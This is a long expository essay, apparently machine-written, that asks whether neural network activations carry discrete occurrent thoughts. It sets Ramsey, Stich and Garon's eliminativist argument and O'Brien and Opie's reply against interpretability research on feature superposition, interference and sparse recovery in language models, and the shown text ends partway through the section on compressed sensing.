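# Superposition in Neural Network Activations and Whether Occurrent Thoughts Are Discrete

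## Why activations were thought discrete and weights were not

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Since the 1980s, philosophers have asked whether such a network could have ordinary thoughts, which a person can hold, lack, act on or ignore individually. According to a well-known argument, what the network has learned can't take this form, because training spreads that knowledge over one shared set of connections, so no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur. The network's activity at a given instant seemed much less of a problem, because each unit has a definite level of activity and together these levels look like one definite state. Research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, has cast doubt on this, since the same activity levels can then carry many contents at once.

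### Units, weights and two kinds of thought

A unit holds a single number, its activation. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit raises or lowers another's activation. To compute its activation, the receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function, often one that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same while the activations change with every input.

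A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The activations of four units make a vector with four entries, which one can picture as a point in a space with four axes, one for each unit. The dot product of two vectors of equal length is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. A unit weighs its inputs by taking a dot product. Its new activation is f(**w** · **a** + b), where **a** is the vector of incoming activations, **w** the vector of the unit's weights, b its bias and f the squeezing function. The dot product also measures how much two patterns overlap. For patterns of 0s and 1s, it equals the number of active units they share.

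Philosophers distinguish occurrent thoughts from standing beliefs, a distinction that closely resembles the one between activations and weights. Someone who looks out of the window and thinks that it has started to rain has an occurrent thought, one that is active now. The same person's belief that Paris is in France is a standing belief, which they have held for years and keep even while asleep. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, usually take the weights to encode what a system knows and the activations to encode what it is currently taking in or working out. If the two distinctions match, standing beliefs correspond to weights and occurrent thoughts to activations.

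### What common sense asks of a belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if a certain family of networks turns out to be the correct account of human memory, then beliefs will turn out not to exist, just like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning bodies gave off. They take no side on whether the networks are correct, and they expect some readers to conclude instead that the networks must be wrong as models of the mind because beliefs plainly exist.

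The argument depends on an account of what a belief would have to be, which Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs, desires and similar states are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help cause other such states and, ultimately, behaviour.

Meanings matter here because common sense uses them to state its generalisations. People who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby. People who think that mountain snow always delays the train, and then hear that it has snowed there, usually conclude that the train will be late. These generalisations would be useless unless "believes that the train will be late" picked out people who are alike in some psychologically real way.

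To illustrate discreteness, suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People find this story coherent. Ramsey and colleagues accept that holding this belief requires knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that acquiring it will often bring other beliefs with it. They claim only that, given this background knowledge, a person can gain or lose the belief while their other beliefs stay the same.

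Their other two cases concern beliefs and desires in action, and they matter more to the argument. Alice goes to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it there, and she also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either pair of belief and desire would have been enough, but which one moved her is a question of fact. Common sense allows that on this occasion only the wish to see the assistant did, even though the wish to send e-mail might well have led her to go if she hadn't had the other.

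The same point applies to inference, as in the example of Inspector Clouseau. Clouseau believes that the butler claims he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his beliefs about the hotel, his beliefs about the train, or both, and on the common-sense view there is typically a fact about which he used. He might have known for months that the hotel was closed without using that belief in this inference.

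In older models of memory, both stored beliefs and their activation could be discrete. In a semantic network of the kind Collins and Quillian developed in the early 1970s, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, and can check after a search whether the node for "cats have paws" became active. Some present-day language agents, programs built around a language model, come close to this arrangement by keeping natural-language records of their beliefs and goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents very plausibly have beliefs and desires in the sense of Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who held that thoughts are sentence-like symbols in the head. A belief stored as a line of text in a file is about as discrete as a belief could be, unlike information stored in the language model's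 weights.

### Two networks and one extra proposition

The problem arises for networks that meet three conditions. First, they encode information widely across their weights and biases, so a given proposition has no identifiable location. Second, their individual hidden units, which lie between input and output, do not represent anything easy to name. Third, their makers propose them as theories of cognition itself, not as descriptions of the hardware that runs a more traditional program. The opposite design is the straightforward one of giving each entity its own computing element, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation.

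Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its training set was sixteen short propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur", "Fish have gills") and six false ("Cats have gills", "Fish have fleas"). Each proposition is a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, with the first eight digits for the animal and the last eight for the property. Dogs are 11000011 and cats are 11001100. The dot product of the dog code with itself is 4, and with the cat code it is 2, so the two animals share half their active units before any learning. An output near 1 counts as "true" and an output near 0 as "false". They trained the network by back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every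 false one.

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, Network A has 68 weights and 5 biases. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight of the sixteen input units, so computing the answer uses 32 of the first layer's 64 weights, the 4 weights to the output and all 5 biases, 41 numbers in total. Each of the 41 also contributes to the answer on some other proposition. According to Ramsey and colleagues, no part of Network A is its belief that dogs have fur. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition played a causal role in a given computation, because the network has no separate representation of it.

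Network B had the same design and training as Network A, plus a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the added node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues find no difference that corresponds to the added proposition. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because back-propagation normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained separately on the same sixteen propositions would probably also differ in many places. Comparing A with B therefore mixes the effect of the extra proposition with the effect of different starting weights. Training the finished Network A on "Fish have eggs" and checking which weights changed would have been a cleaner test.

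Ramsey and colleagues also use the two networks to attack the idea that people who share a belief form a natural group. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would a network trained on a few more or fewer propositions. But Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks share no feature that could be described in terms of weights and units and used in a scientific law. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind, but they call the corresponding class of networks only "a chaotically disjunctive set". They consider this obvious from how such networks store information, and did not use any statistical method to look for a shared feature.

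### Replies to the critics

Some critics called the networks toys and doubted that the design would scale to thousands of propositions, or that it could take in one new fact at a time, as Henry does when somebody tells him where the keys are. Ramsey and colleagues partly answer this by noting that Network A gave the right output for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" without having met either in training. But they do not think they need an answer, because their claim is a conditional, and it would still be true if the critics showed that its "if" part was false.

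Other critics accepted the networks but suggested that they might contain discrete beliefs in a code that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone reading the memory would struggle to locate the sentence. A programmer who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and leave every other one intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that such a code is impossible in a network, and that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if one were found. But they put the burden on the critic to give a reason to expect one. That was fair in 1990, when few people had tools for looking, but better tools could still overturn their conclusion.

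A more specific proposal is that each belief is a pattern of activation in the network's hidden units. When Network A is given "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the activations (21, 75, 73, 12). Each proposition produces its own set of four numbers, and therefore its own point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues call it "singularly implausible" that these points are beliefs, for two reasons. First, beliefs can last for years, but an activation pattern exists only while the network has the relevant proposition as its input. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though the belief had probably not come up today until they read this sentence. Second, people have an enormous number of beliefs at once, whereas "at any given time a network exhibits at most one pattern of activation".

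The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested a possible way around this: the standing belief could be the disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry, and Network A is disposed to arrive at (21, 75, 73, 12) on receiving "Dogs have fur", whatever its units are doing now. Some people added that the distinction between standing and occurrent belief would then apply to networks, with dispositions as the standing beliefs and the patterns themselves as the occurrent ones.

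Ramsey and colleagues agree that the dispositions last, but object that they cannot be separated, because the same weights dispose the network to give all of its responses. When the network responds to some proposition p, it also has dispositions to respond to q and to r, but there is no obvious way to say that the disposition concerning q contributed to the response on this occasion and the one concerning r did not. Clouseau's case requires this distinction, because only one of his two beliefs, either the one about the hotel or the one about the train, plays a causal role.

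This is the best of their replies as an argument about weights, but Network A illustrates it poorly because it does not make inferences. It takes in one proposition and returns a verdict, with no step at which information about a hotel could lead to a conclusion about a butler. Because it has no premises, it cannot have one active and another idle, however it stores information. Network A shows that storage is shared, but it cannot show that, in a network that did reason from premises, there would be no fact about which ones it had used.

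Showing that there are no discrete beliefs would not by itself show that there are no beliefs. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory and still talk about belief, because he thought the word refers to a real kind that we only dimly understand and that a mature psychology will describe properly. Ramsey and colleagues think this is too generous, because the same reasoning would let one say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. They admit that where to draw the line is a judgment call.

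### What nobody tested about the pattern

Ramsey and colleagues reject the hidden-unit pattern as a standing belief because it is brief and because the network has only one at a time. Its brevity does not rule it out as an occurrent thought, since occurrent thoughts are supposed to be brief. The critics had described the pattern as a "functionally discrete state of the system", and Ramsey and colleagues do not dispute that description in their reply. They never ask the same questions about the pattern that they ask about the weights: whether one part of (21, 75, 73, 12) stands for dogs and another for fur, whether one part could change while the other stayed the same, and whether the output unit responds to both or only to one.

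Their remark about "at most one pattern" may have made these questions look settled. Four units do have only one pattern of activations at a time, but that doesn't determine how many contents the pattern has. A ship's single position at noon, for example, gives both a latitude and a longitude.

This matters for Clouseau's inference. To conclude from the hotel that the butler is lying, he has to combine at least two beliefs, that the butler claims to have been at the hotel and that the hotel is closed. If the train contributed as well, as Ramsey and colleagues allow, he needs four. Suppose that a belief has to be active to contribute, which they seem to assume when they speak of a belief being "activated or used". A network with one pattern at a time could then take the premises in turn, with each leaving some trace for the next, or it could have several active within a single pattern. If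 several share a pattern, the old question about the weights also arises for activations: which of the premises in the pattern contributed to the conclusion?

Ramsey and colleagues cannot reply that a network's standing beliefs can guide an inference without ever becoming active, because they have just argued that the network's standing dispositions cannot act separately. The reply may well be true of people.

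### The case for treating activations differently

O'Brien and Opie (1999) defend the asymmetry more carefully in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*. They argue that conscious experience is the brain's explicit representation of information, in the form of stable patterns of activation. One can set consciousness aside and keep their account of how networks code information, which is the part of the theory that bears on discreteness.

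O'Brien and Opie adapt categories from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Information is explicit when a physically distinct object encodes it, as a symbol does on the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. It is potentially explicit when the system has no such object yet but could produce one. For example, a pocket calculator contains no record that 17 times 23 is 391, but it can compute and display the answer.

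Training enables a network to settle into different stable activation patterns in response to different inputs. O'Brien and Opie argue that each stable pattern is explicit because it is a physically discrete object with "a single semantic value". They write that "no activation pattern ever represents more than one distinct content". By contrast, each weight contributes to every stable pattern the network can produce, so the same weights store many items together, and the stored information is only potentially explicit.

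Ramsey and colleagues held that it makes no sense to ask which stored belief acted, but O'Brien and Opie hold that all of them act. A Turing machine cannot use information that it could write down but has not. In a network, the weights that store the information also do the processing, so all the stored information is causally active whenever the network responds to an input. This view still does not accommodate the Clouseau example, which requires that a belief can sit idle while another acts.

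O'Brien and Opie include only stable patterns because a network's activations change rapidly while it is settling. During that time, they argue, there is no determinate pattern and so no single object with a fixed interpretation. They count a pattern as stable when the neurons in a network fire simultaneously at a constant rate. Several commentators pointed out that this definition is incomplete without a time scale, and O'Brien and Opie agreed. The psychologists Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez raised a further objection. In many network models, one part starts processing another part's output before that output has settled. Unsettled patterns therefore have effects too, and Cleeremans and Jiménez see no reason to call them any less representational. If they are right, even the claim that an activation is one definite state depends partly on the length of time considered.

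The philosopher Dan Lloyd had already made nearly the same distinction. In a passage that O'Brien and Opie quote, Lloyd identifies conscious states of mind with vectors of activation, and the unconscious with capacities "latent in the weights or connection strengths of the network". Lloyd meant all activation patterns, stable or not, and later suggested that one might restrict the claim to the hidden layer. This view makes activations current and weights latent, but it does not require each vector to carry only one content. O'Brien and Opie add that claim, which needs its own argument.

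The philosopher Hugh Clapin objected that activations can superpose contents too. The thesis *Distributed Representation* similarly treats semantic superposition as the essence of distribution in both synapses and neural activity. O'Brien and Opie now reply to Clapin that being a physically discrete object is not enough for explicitness. The physical resources that encode one item must also be distinct from those that encode others, and they call patterns that meet this condition "semantically discrete".

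O'Brien and Opie think activation patterns meet the condition because of how a pattern gets its content. Each stable pattern that a trained network can produce can be plotted as a point, and statistical methods such as cluster analysis reveal how the points are arranged. This arrangement, which they call the network's representational landscape, mirrors the domain that the network has learned. Their example is NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that converts English spelling into speech sounds. Variations in the pattern over its 80 hidden units systematically mirror variations in how letters correspond to sounds. A pattern has its content because of where it lies in the landscape. They conclude that activation patterns cannot be superposed, since no pattern can lie at two points at once.

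That last step works only if each point has a single content. O'Brien and Opie describe treating location as what fixes content as standard practice among modellers, but one location might fix more than one content. The ship at noon is in only one place, and that place fixes both its latitude and its longitude.

The condition about distinct resources also needs qualification, because in Network A the patterns for "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills" use the same four hidden units. They are separate only because they occur at different times, whereas the weights must store everything the network has learned at once. This difference is real and is probably the soundest part of the case for treating activations as discrete, but it holds only if the network represents one content at a time.

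O'Brien and Opie explain how a mind could entertain several things at once by treating the brain as a collection of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of specialised networks. Each has its own pattern, so many explicit representations exist side by side from moment to moment. The psychologist Max Coltheart tested this account with the example of a trainspotter who has just identified a train across the Thames as a Class 156 Sprinter when a B-2 bomber appears above it. On O'Brien and Opie's view, the states for the train and the plane can coexist because they are in different networks. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train could likewise each have their own network, although both concern the butler's movements and it is not obvious why they would be in different specialised networks. The proposal does not explain how two thoughts could coexist if they had to share one network.

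It is also unclear how far the theory extends to artificial systems. O'Brien and Opie hold that a digital simulation of a network contains only symbols describing an activation pattern, not the pattern itself. Read strictly, this excludes nearly every artificial network in use, including language models. But their argument about content does not seem to need this restriction, and they illustrate the argument with NETtalk, which ran as a simulation.

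### Three things "discrete" can mean

Part of the difficulty is the word "discrete", which covers at least three properties in these exchanges.

Calling a thought discrete can mean that it corresponds to a distinct point in activation space, such as the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12). The critics who proposed hidden-unit patterns as beliefs relied on this sense, and the argument from the representational landscape establishes only this. But Network A's 73 weights and biases also make up one point, in a space of 73 dimensions, and that point is as definite as any activation. If being a definite point were enough, the weights would count as discrete too, and there would be no asymmetry between weights and activations. Being a definite point also doesn't imply gaps between thoughts. Activations vary continuously, and O'Brien and Opie rely on this when they explain similar colour experiences as neighbouring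 points.

"Discrete" can also mean that a thought is a separable part of the whole state, one that could be added, removed or read off without changing the rest. Henry's belief about the keys is discrete in this sense, and so is the ship's longitude, which can change while the latitude stays the same. Ramsey and colleagues deny that the weights have such parts. Knowing that an activation is a single point does not tell us whether it has them. Nor can we tell from a list of numbers alone which parts are meaningful, since a navigator could lay a tilted grid over the same sea and read a different pair of numbers off the same position.

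In the strongest sense, a thought is discrete if it is an independent cause, which can act while other thoughts present at the same moment have no effect. Alice's wish to see her assistant is discrete in this sense if it took her to the office and her wish to send e-mail did not. Propositional modularity requires both this and separability, and a thought can be separable without being an independent cause. For example, an analyst might read some content off an activation vector with perfect accuracy even though nothing later in the network responds to it. Similarly, a ship's longitude determines how far its solar time differs from Greenwich time and its latitude does not, but one learns this by watching the sun, not from the chart alone.

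## The case that activations are superposed too

In his 1989 dissertation *Distributed Representation*, written a year before Ramsey and colleagues published their argument, the philosopher Tim van Gelder defined a scheme as distributed when a single point in the space of possible states represents many contents at once. A trained set of weights is one such point, and so is the pattern of activation at a given instant. If a network can't have discrete stored beliefs because its weights pack many contents into one point, its activations seem unable to contain discrete thoughts for the same reason.

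Van Gelder later counted two contents as superposed if the same resources represent both. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a section of a cognitive science textbook, quotes his two examples from 1991: patterns of activity that share a set of units, and associations that share a set of weights. Network A's patterns for different propositions share units but never occur at the same moment, so the activity example is a weak form of superposition. O'Brien and Opie can accept this form, but they deny the dissertation's stronger claim that one pattern can have several contents at once. Research on language models has since made that claim more precise.

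### Features as directions

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a mid-sized model, 4,096 entries is a typical length for the vector.

A widespread hypothesis is that the residual stream represents features, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", as directions. Each feature has a fixed vector **w** and a strength f that depends on the input, and the activation is the sum f₁**w**₁ + f₂**w**₂ + f₃**w**₃ + …. Some of the early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that networks use for individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for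 "queen". *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts that researchers have both read from the residual stream and altered by pushing along a direction. It also raises the problem that the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features for a model to represent.

If features are directions, the individual entries of the vector matter less than they seemed to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to a word embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with completely different entries. The paper treats the residual stream the same way. An activation looked like one definite state because every entry has a definite value, but that is little evidence of which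 contents it has.

Features can also share entries and still be read separately. Suppose one feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and another has (0.71, −0.71). Both entries respond to both features, so on the resource definition the two are fully superposed. But the directions are perpendicular, so the dot product of the activation with either direction gives that feature's strength exactly, whatever the other's strength is. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron could respond to several unrelated concepts without any superposition.

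Researchers who study the insides of trained networks therefore use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean representing more features than a space has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls superposition a subtype of distributed representation. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with some of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a single decoding method must be able to recover each feature's strength to within a stated error. Without that condition, features that the network had lost would count as superposed.

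### Three features in two dimensions

To see what overlap does, suppose a network has two units and three features, "hotel", "train" and "butler". Their directions are (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −½. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

| Strengths (hotel, train, butler) | Activation | Readings (hotel, train, butler) |
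|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ |
| 1, 1, 0 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only "hotel" is active, its own reading is correct, but the other two are −½ when they should be 0. This error is called interference. If strengths are never negative, a later unit can easily remove it by applying a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The readings then become 1, 0, 0, so three features fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

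When "hotel" and "train" are both active, each lowers the other's reading by half. The ReLU still picks out the right pair, but at half their true strength. The "hotel" reading by itself doesn't show whether "hotel" is active alone at half strength or at full strength alongside "train".

When all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which none is active. If Clouseau's mind worked like this, having the hotel, the train and the butler in mind at once would be indistinguishable from having nothing in mind.

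The same cancellation explains why strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give the same vector. The second list adds 1 to every strength, and equal amounts of all three features add up to zero. Someone who knows in advance that at least one feature is off can still recover the strengths, because only one list that meets this condition fits any given vector. That knowledge has to come from outside the vector, such as from experience of which features tend to occur together.

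### What the toy models showed

By 2022 several researchers had suspected that neural networks use superposition, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration. They built networks small enough that they could specify the true features. Each input was a list of feature strengths, each of which was 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the list by a matrix to compress it into fewer dimensions, then tried to rebuild it using the transpose of that matrix, a bias and a ReLU. Training reduced the squared error, with more weight on the features they had marked as important.

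One such network had five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, as two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

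It is easiest to see why sparsity matters with two features in one dimension, a case Shi and colleagues work out exactly. Each feature independently has strength 1 with probability p and is otherwise off. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1. ReLU readouts are correct unless both features are on, which happens with probability p². The features then cancel and the readouts miss both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature properly and ignoring the other has an expected error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. As Elhage and colleagues note, a network that shares the dimension can no longer represent the two features together, but this causes little error when p is small because they rarely occur together.

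In larger networks with equally important features, the features formed small groups such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with each group perpendicular to the rest. So training did produce the arrangement of three directions in the plane. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their set-up, and thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. Their caution seems right, since Shi and colleagues report that a different training objective favours one large block of overlapping features over small shapes, and that features which tend to occur together can form clusters and circles.

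### Evidence from large models

Language models are harder to test because nobody knows their true features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, got around this by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the output head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token, in four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Some overlap was certain, because more than fifty thousand tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between tokens shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d as the width d grows. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on width shrinks in proportion to 1/d^0.91, close to the 1/d that their toy model predicts.

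The match in prediction error is suggestive, but the overlap result is less so, because random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The rows of the output head are also weights, so they show which directions a model can use at its last step, but not what is active in the middle layers.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) started from a theoretical prediction that a network computing with superposed features must suppress interference while preserving real features. The network's later layers should therefore respond more to a push along a real feature direction than along a mixture of two. To get candidate directions, they averaged the differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards these directions, or towards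 mixtures of them, and measured how far they had to rotate it before the second-to-last layer changed substantially.

They summarised the results with an exponent that equals 2 if only the size of the push matters and exceeds 2 if the candidate directions are special. The exponent was about 2.3 across six models, and about 2 for random directions. By their formula, 2.3 means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone. The effect is small, but it appeared in models from six different families. The result fits superposition because a response with an exponent of exactly 2 can single out at most d directions, and a higher exponent removes that limit, though it doesn't show that the models use more than d.

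Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the earlier evidence for superposition in language models as indirect. Most of it comes from sparse autoencoders, trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Their own evidence and that of Liu and colleagues is also indirect, because neither group counted more recoverable features than dimensions in a middle layer. Superposition is still the best available explanation of how models with a few thousand dimensions handle so many concepts.

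### Interference in thousands of dimensions

A two-dimensional example makes interference look worse than it would be in a language model. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) estimates interference for features with random directions. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions they average 1/d. The dot product of two random unit vectors therefore averages zero and has variance 1/d. If k features are active at strength 1, the reading of an inactive feature is the sum of k such products. Their variances add up to k/d, so the typical error is √(k/d). *Some costs of superposition* compares this to a random walk, in which steps up and steps down partly cancel. The error is slightly smaller for an active feature, because only the other k − 1 features interfere with it.

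At d = 4,096, the typical error is 0.08 with 25 active features and 0.31 with 400. An active feature reads about 1. Suppose a model has a million possible features, and a feature counts as active if its reading is above ½. With 25 features active, ½ is 6.4 times the typical error, and a normal distribution predicts essentially no false alarms. With 400 active, ½ is only 1.6 times the typical error, so about 5% of the inactive features, roughly 55,000, would be wrongly counted as active. That is more than a hundred false alarms for each active feature. Simple linear readouts would not be able to tell them apart from the active features, though a more sophisticated decoder might.

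The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the number a network could represent. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved a version of this for linear readouts that must work for every combination of k active features. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Vompa shows that k times that logarithm is enough if the readouts only have to work for a given combination with high probability.

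Some popular accounts overstate how many nearly perpendicular vectors can fit in a space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a claim that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to one another. A bound from 1974, which Liu and colleagues also use, rules this out, because it requires at least one pair to be nearly 6 degrees from perpendicular. For the same number of vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the bound requires a deviation of less than 1 degree, so the general point still holds at the scale of a real language model.

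The directions learned in training need not be random. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" may point in similar directions because they often occur together, and then the presence of either raises the reading for the other. This helps with ordinary text but could hinder a model processing text about Christmas in July. It also makes the two contents less separable, because the reading for one partly reflects whether the other is present.

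### Overlap, co-activation and rival alternatives

None of this yet shows that a network has many thoughts at once. Overlap is a property of the whole set of features a network could represent, so the directions for "hotel", "train" and "butler" overlap even when only "hotel" is active. Co-activation means that several features are active at the same moment, and their directions don't have to overlap. For example, a ship always has both a latitude and a longitude, and these don't interfere. A feature interferes with the reading of another only when it is active and their directions overlap.

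A vector can also lie between two directions because it represents alternatives. Half a unit of "hotel" plus half a unit of "train" gives the activation (¼, 0.43). This could mean that both features are weakly present, or that the next word will be either "hotel" or "train", with equal probability. The activation is the same in both cases, so only the way later layers use it could settle which interpretation is right. Being undecided between two thoughts is different from having both, so evidence that a network represents alternatives would not show that it holds several thoughts at once.

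Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the toy models, explained the tradeoff between overlap and co-activation in an informal 2023 note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*. Four units that can each be on or off have sixteen possible patterns. If each unit stands for a feature, such as "green" or "square", every combination of the four features has its own pattern. Olah calls this composition. If each of the sixteen patterns instead stands for an unrelated item, the code represents four times as many things, but only one at a time, because no patterns are left for combinations. Networks can mix the two strategies if only a few features are active at once, which is the sparse case in which the toy models used superposition.

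So superposition, taken to its limit, gives every pattern exactly one content, which is what O'Brien and Opie believed about activation patterns in general. Finding a million overlapping directions in a model would not show that it has even two thoughts at a given moment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* likewise suggests that a model may use only a small set of its features on each input.

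The set of active features may be small, but it probably has more than one member. A sentence about a closed hotel has a language, a topic and a tense, and a model that used features at all would be unlikely to represent only one of them. But several active features aren't necessarily several thoughts. "Hotel" and "closed" may be two parts of a single thought, and a sum of directions doesn't by itself show how the parts fit together.

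### The argument from parity

In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues rested their case against discrete stored beliefs on shared weights. *Distributed vs. local representation* describes it as standard for one set of weights to represent many associations between inputs and outputs. If the superposition hypothesis is right, much the same is true of the residual stream. Each entry contributes to many features and each feature is spread over many entries, so no group of entries is the thought about the hotel. The strongest conclusion van Gelder's side can draw is that if blending rules out discrete stored beliefs, it also rules out discrete occurrent thoughts.

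The argument requires blending to be the same kind of thing in activations as in weights, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. Unlike the weights, an activation has to represent only the features active now, and with 25 active out of a million, a typical error of 0.08 means the blending is mild. The comparison with weights is more convincing if hundreds of features are active together, or if the important ones overlap much more than random directions would.

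The argument also assumes that sharing resources is enough to rule out discreteness, and this is its weakest premise. The LibreTexts section points out that classical models, including the semantic networks of Collins and Quillian, also superpose contents in van Gelder's sense, because one feature can help to represent many concepts. Yet Ramsey and colleagues used these models to illustrate discrete beliefs. Activations can also share resources and stay distinct, since the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) use both units but remain perfectly separable.

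A defender of parity could instead point to cases where blending destroys information, as when "hotel", "train" and "butler" cancel and leave nothing to separate. Such an activation preserves less than the weights of Network A, which produced the right verdict on all sixteen propositions. But this argument applies only if such collisions happen in ordinary use, and the toy networks used overlapping directions precisely when the features they had to combine were rarely active together.

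The remaining premise is that features are the right things to compare with beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with whole propositions, and "hotel" is not a proposition. If occurrent thoughts are something other than active features, we may not be able to infer whether thoughts are discrete from whether features can be separated.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument links occurrent thoughts to stored beliefs but does not establish whether either are discrete. Someone convinced that occurrent thoughts are discrete can argue in the opposite direction. If an activation can carry discrete thoughts over shared units, then sharing does not by itself rule out discrete beliefs in the weights, and Ramsey and colleagues would need another reason to think that stored beliefs cannot be separated.

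## The case that linear readouts recover discrete thoughts

The argument that activations carry discrete thoughts over shared units depends on whether the contents of an activation can be separated. Mathematically, if an activation is the sum of a few items from a known list, someone with the list can often work out which items were added and in what amounts. Similarly, a piano chord reaches the ear as a single vibration of the air, but a trained listener can name the notes because a piano has only 88 keys and the player pressed just a few. On this view, the parts of an activation can still be recovered after superposition combines them. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete code in the weights would undermine their argument, and a defender of discrete occurrent thoughts can say that researchers have now found such a code in activations.

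The researchers themselves are mostly more cautious. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* goes further, arguing that features work much as concepts do in people.

### Undoing a sum with few parts

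Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements. In general this is impossible, because many lists fit the same measurements, but it can become possible when nearly all the numbers are zero.

In the earlier example, "hotel" and "train" are active and "butler" is not, so the vector of strengths is (1, 1, 0). The task is to recover these three strengths from the activation of the network's two units, (½, 0.87). Because equal amounts of all three features cancel, every list of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) gives this activation. Choosing the list with the fewest active features gives the wrong answer here, because at t = −1 the list is (0, 0, −1), in which only "butler" is active. If strengths can't be negative, t can't be below zero, and any t above zero makes all three features active, so (1, 1, 0) is the only list with fewer than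 three active features. Recovering the right strengths therefore requires assuming both that few features are active and that no strength is negative.

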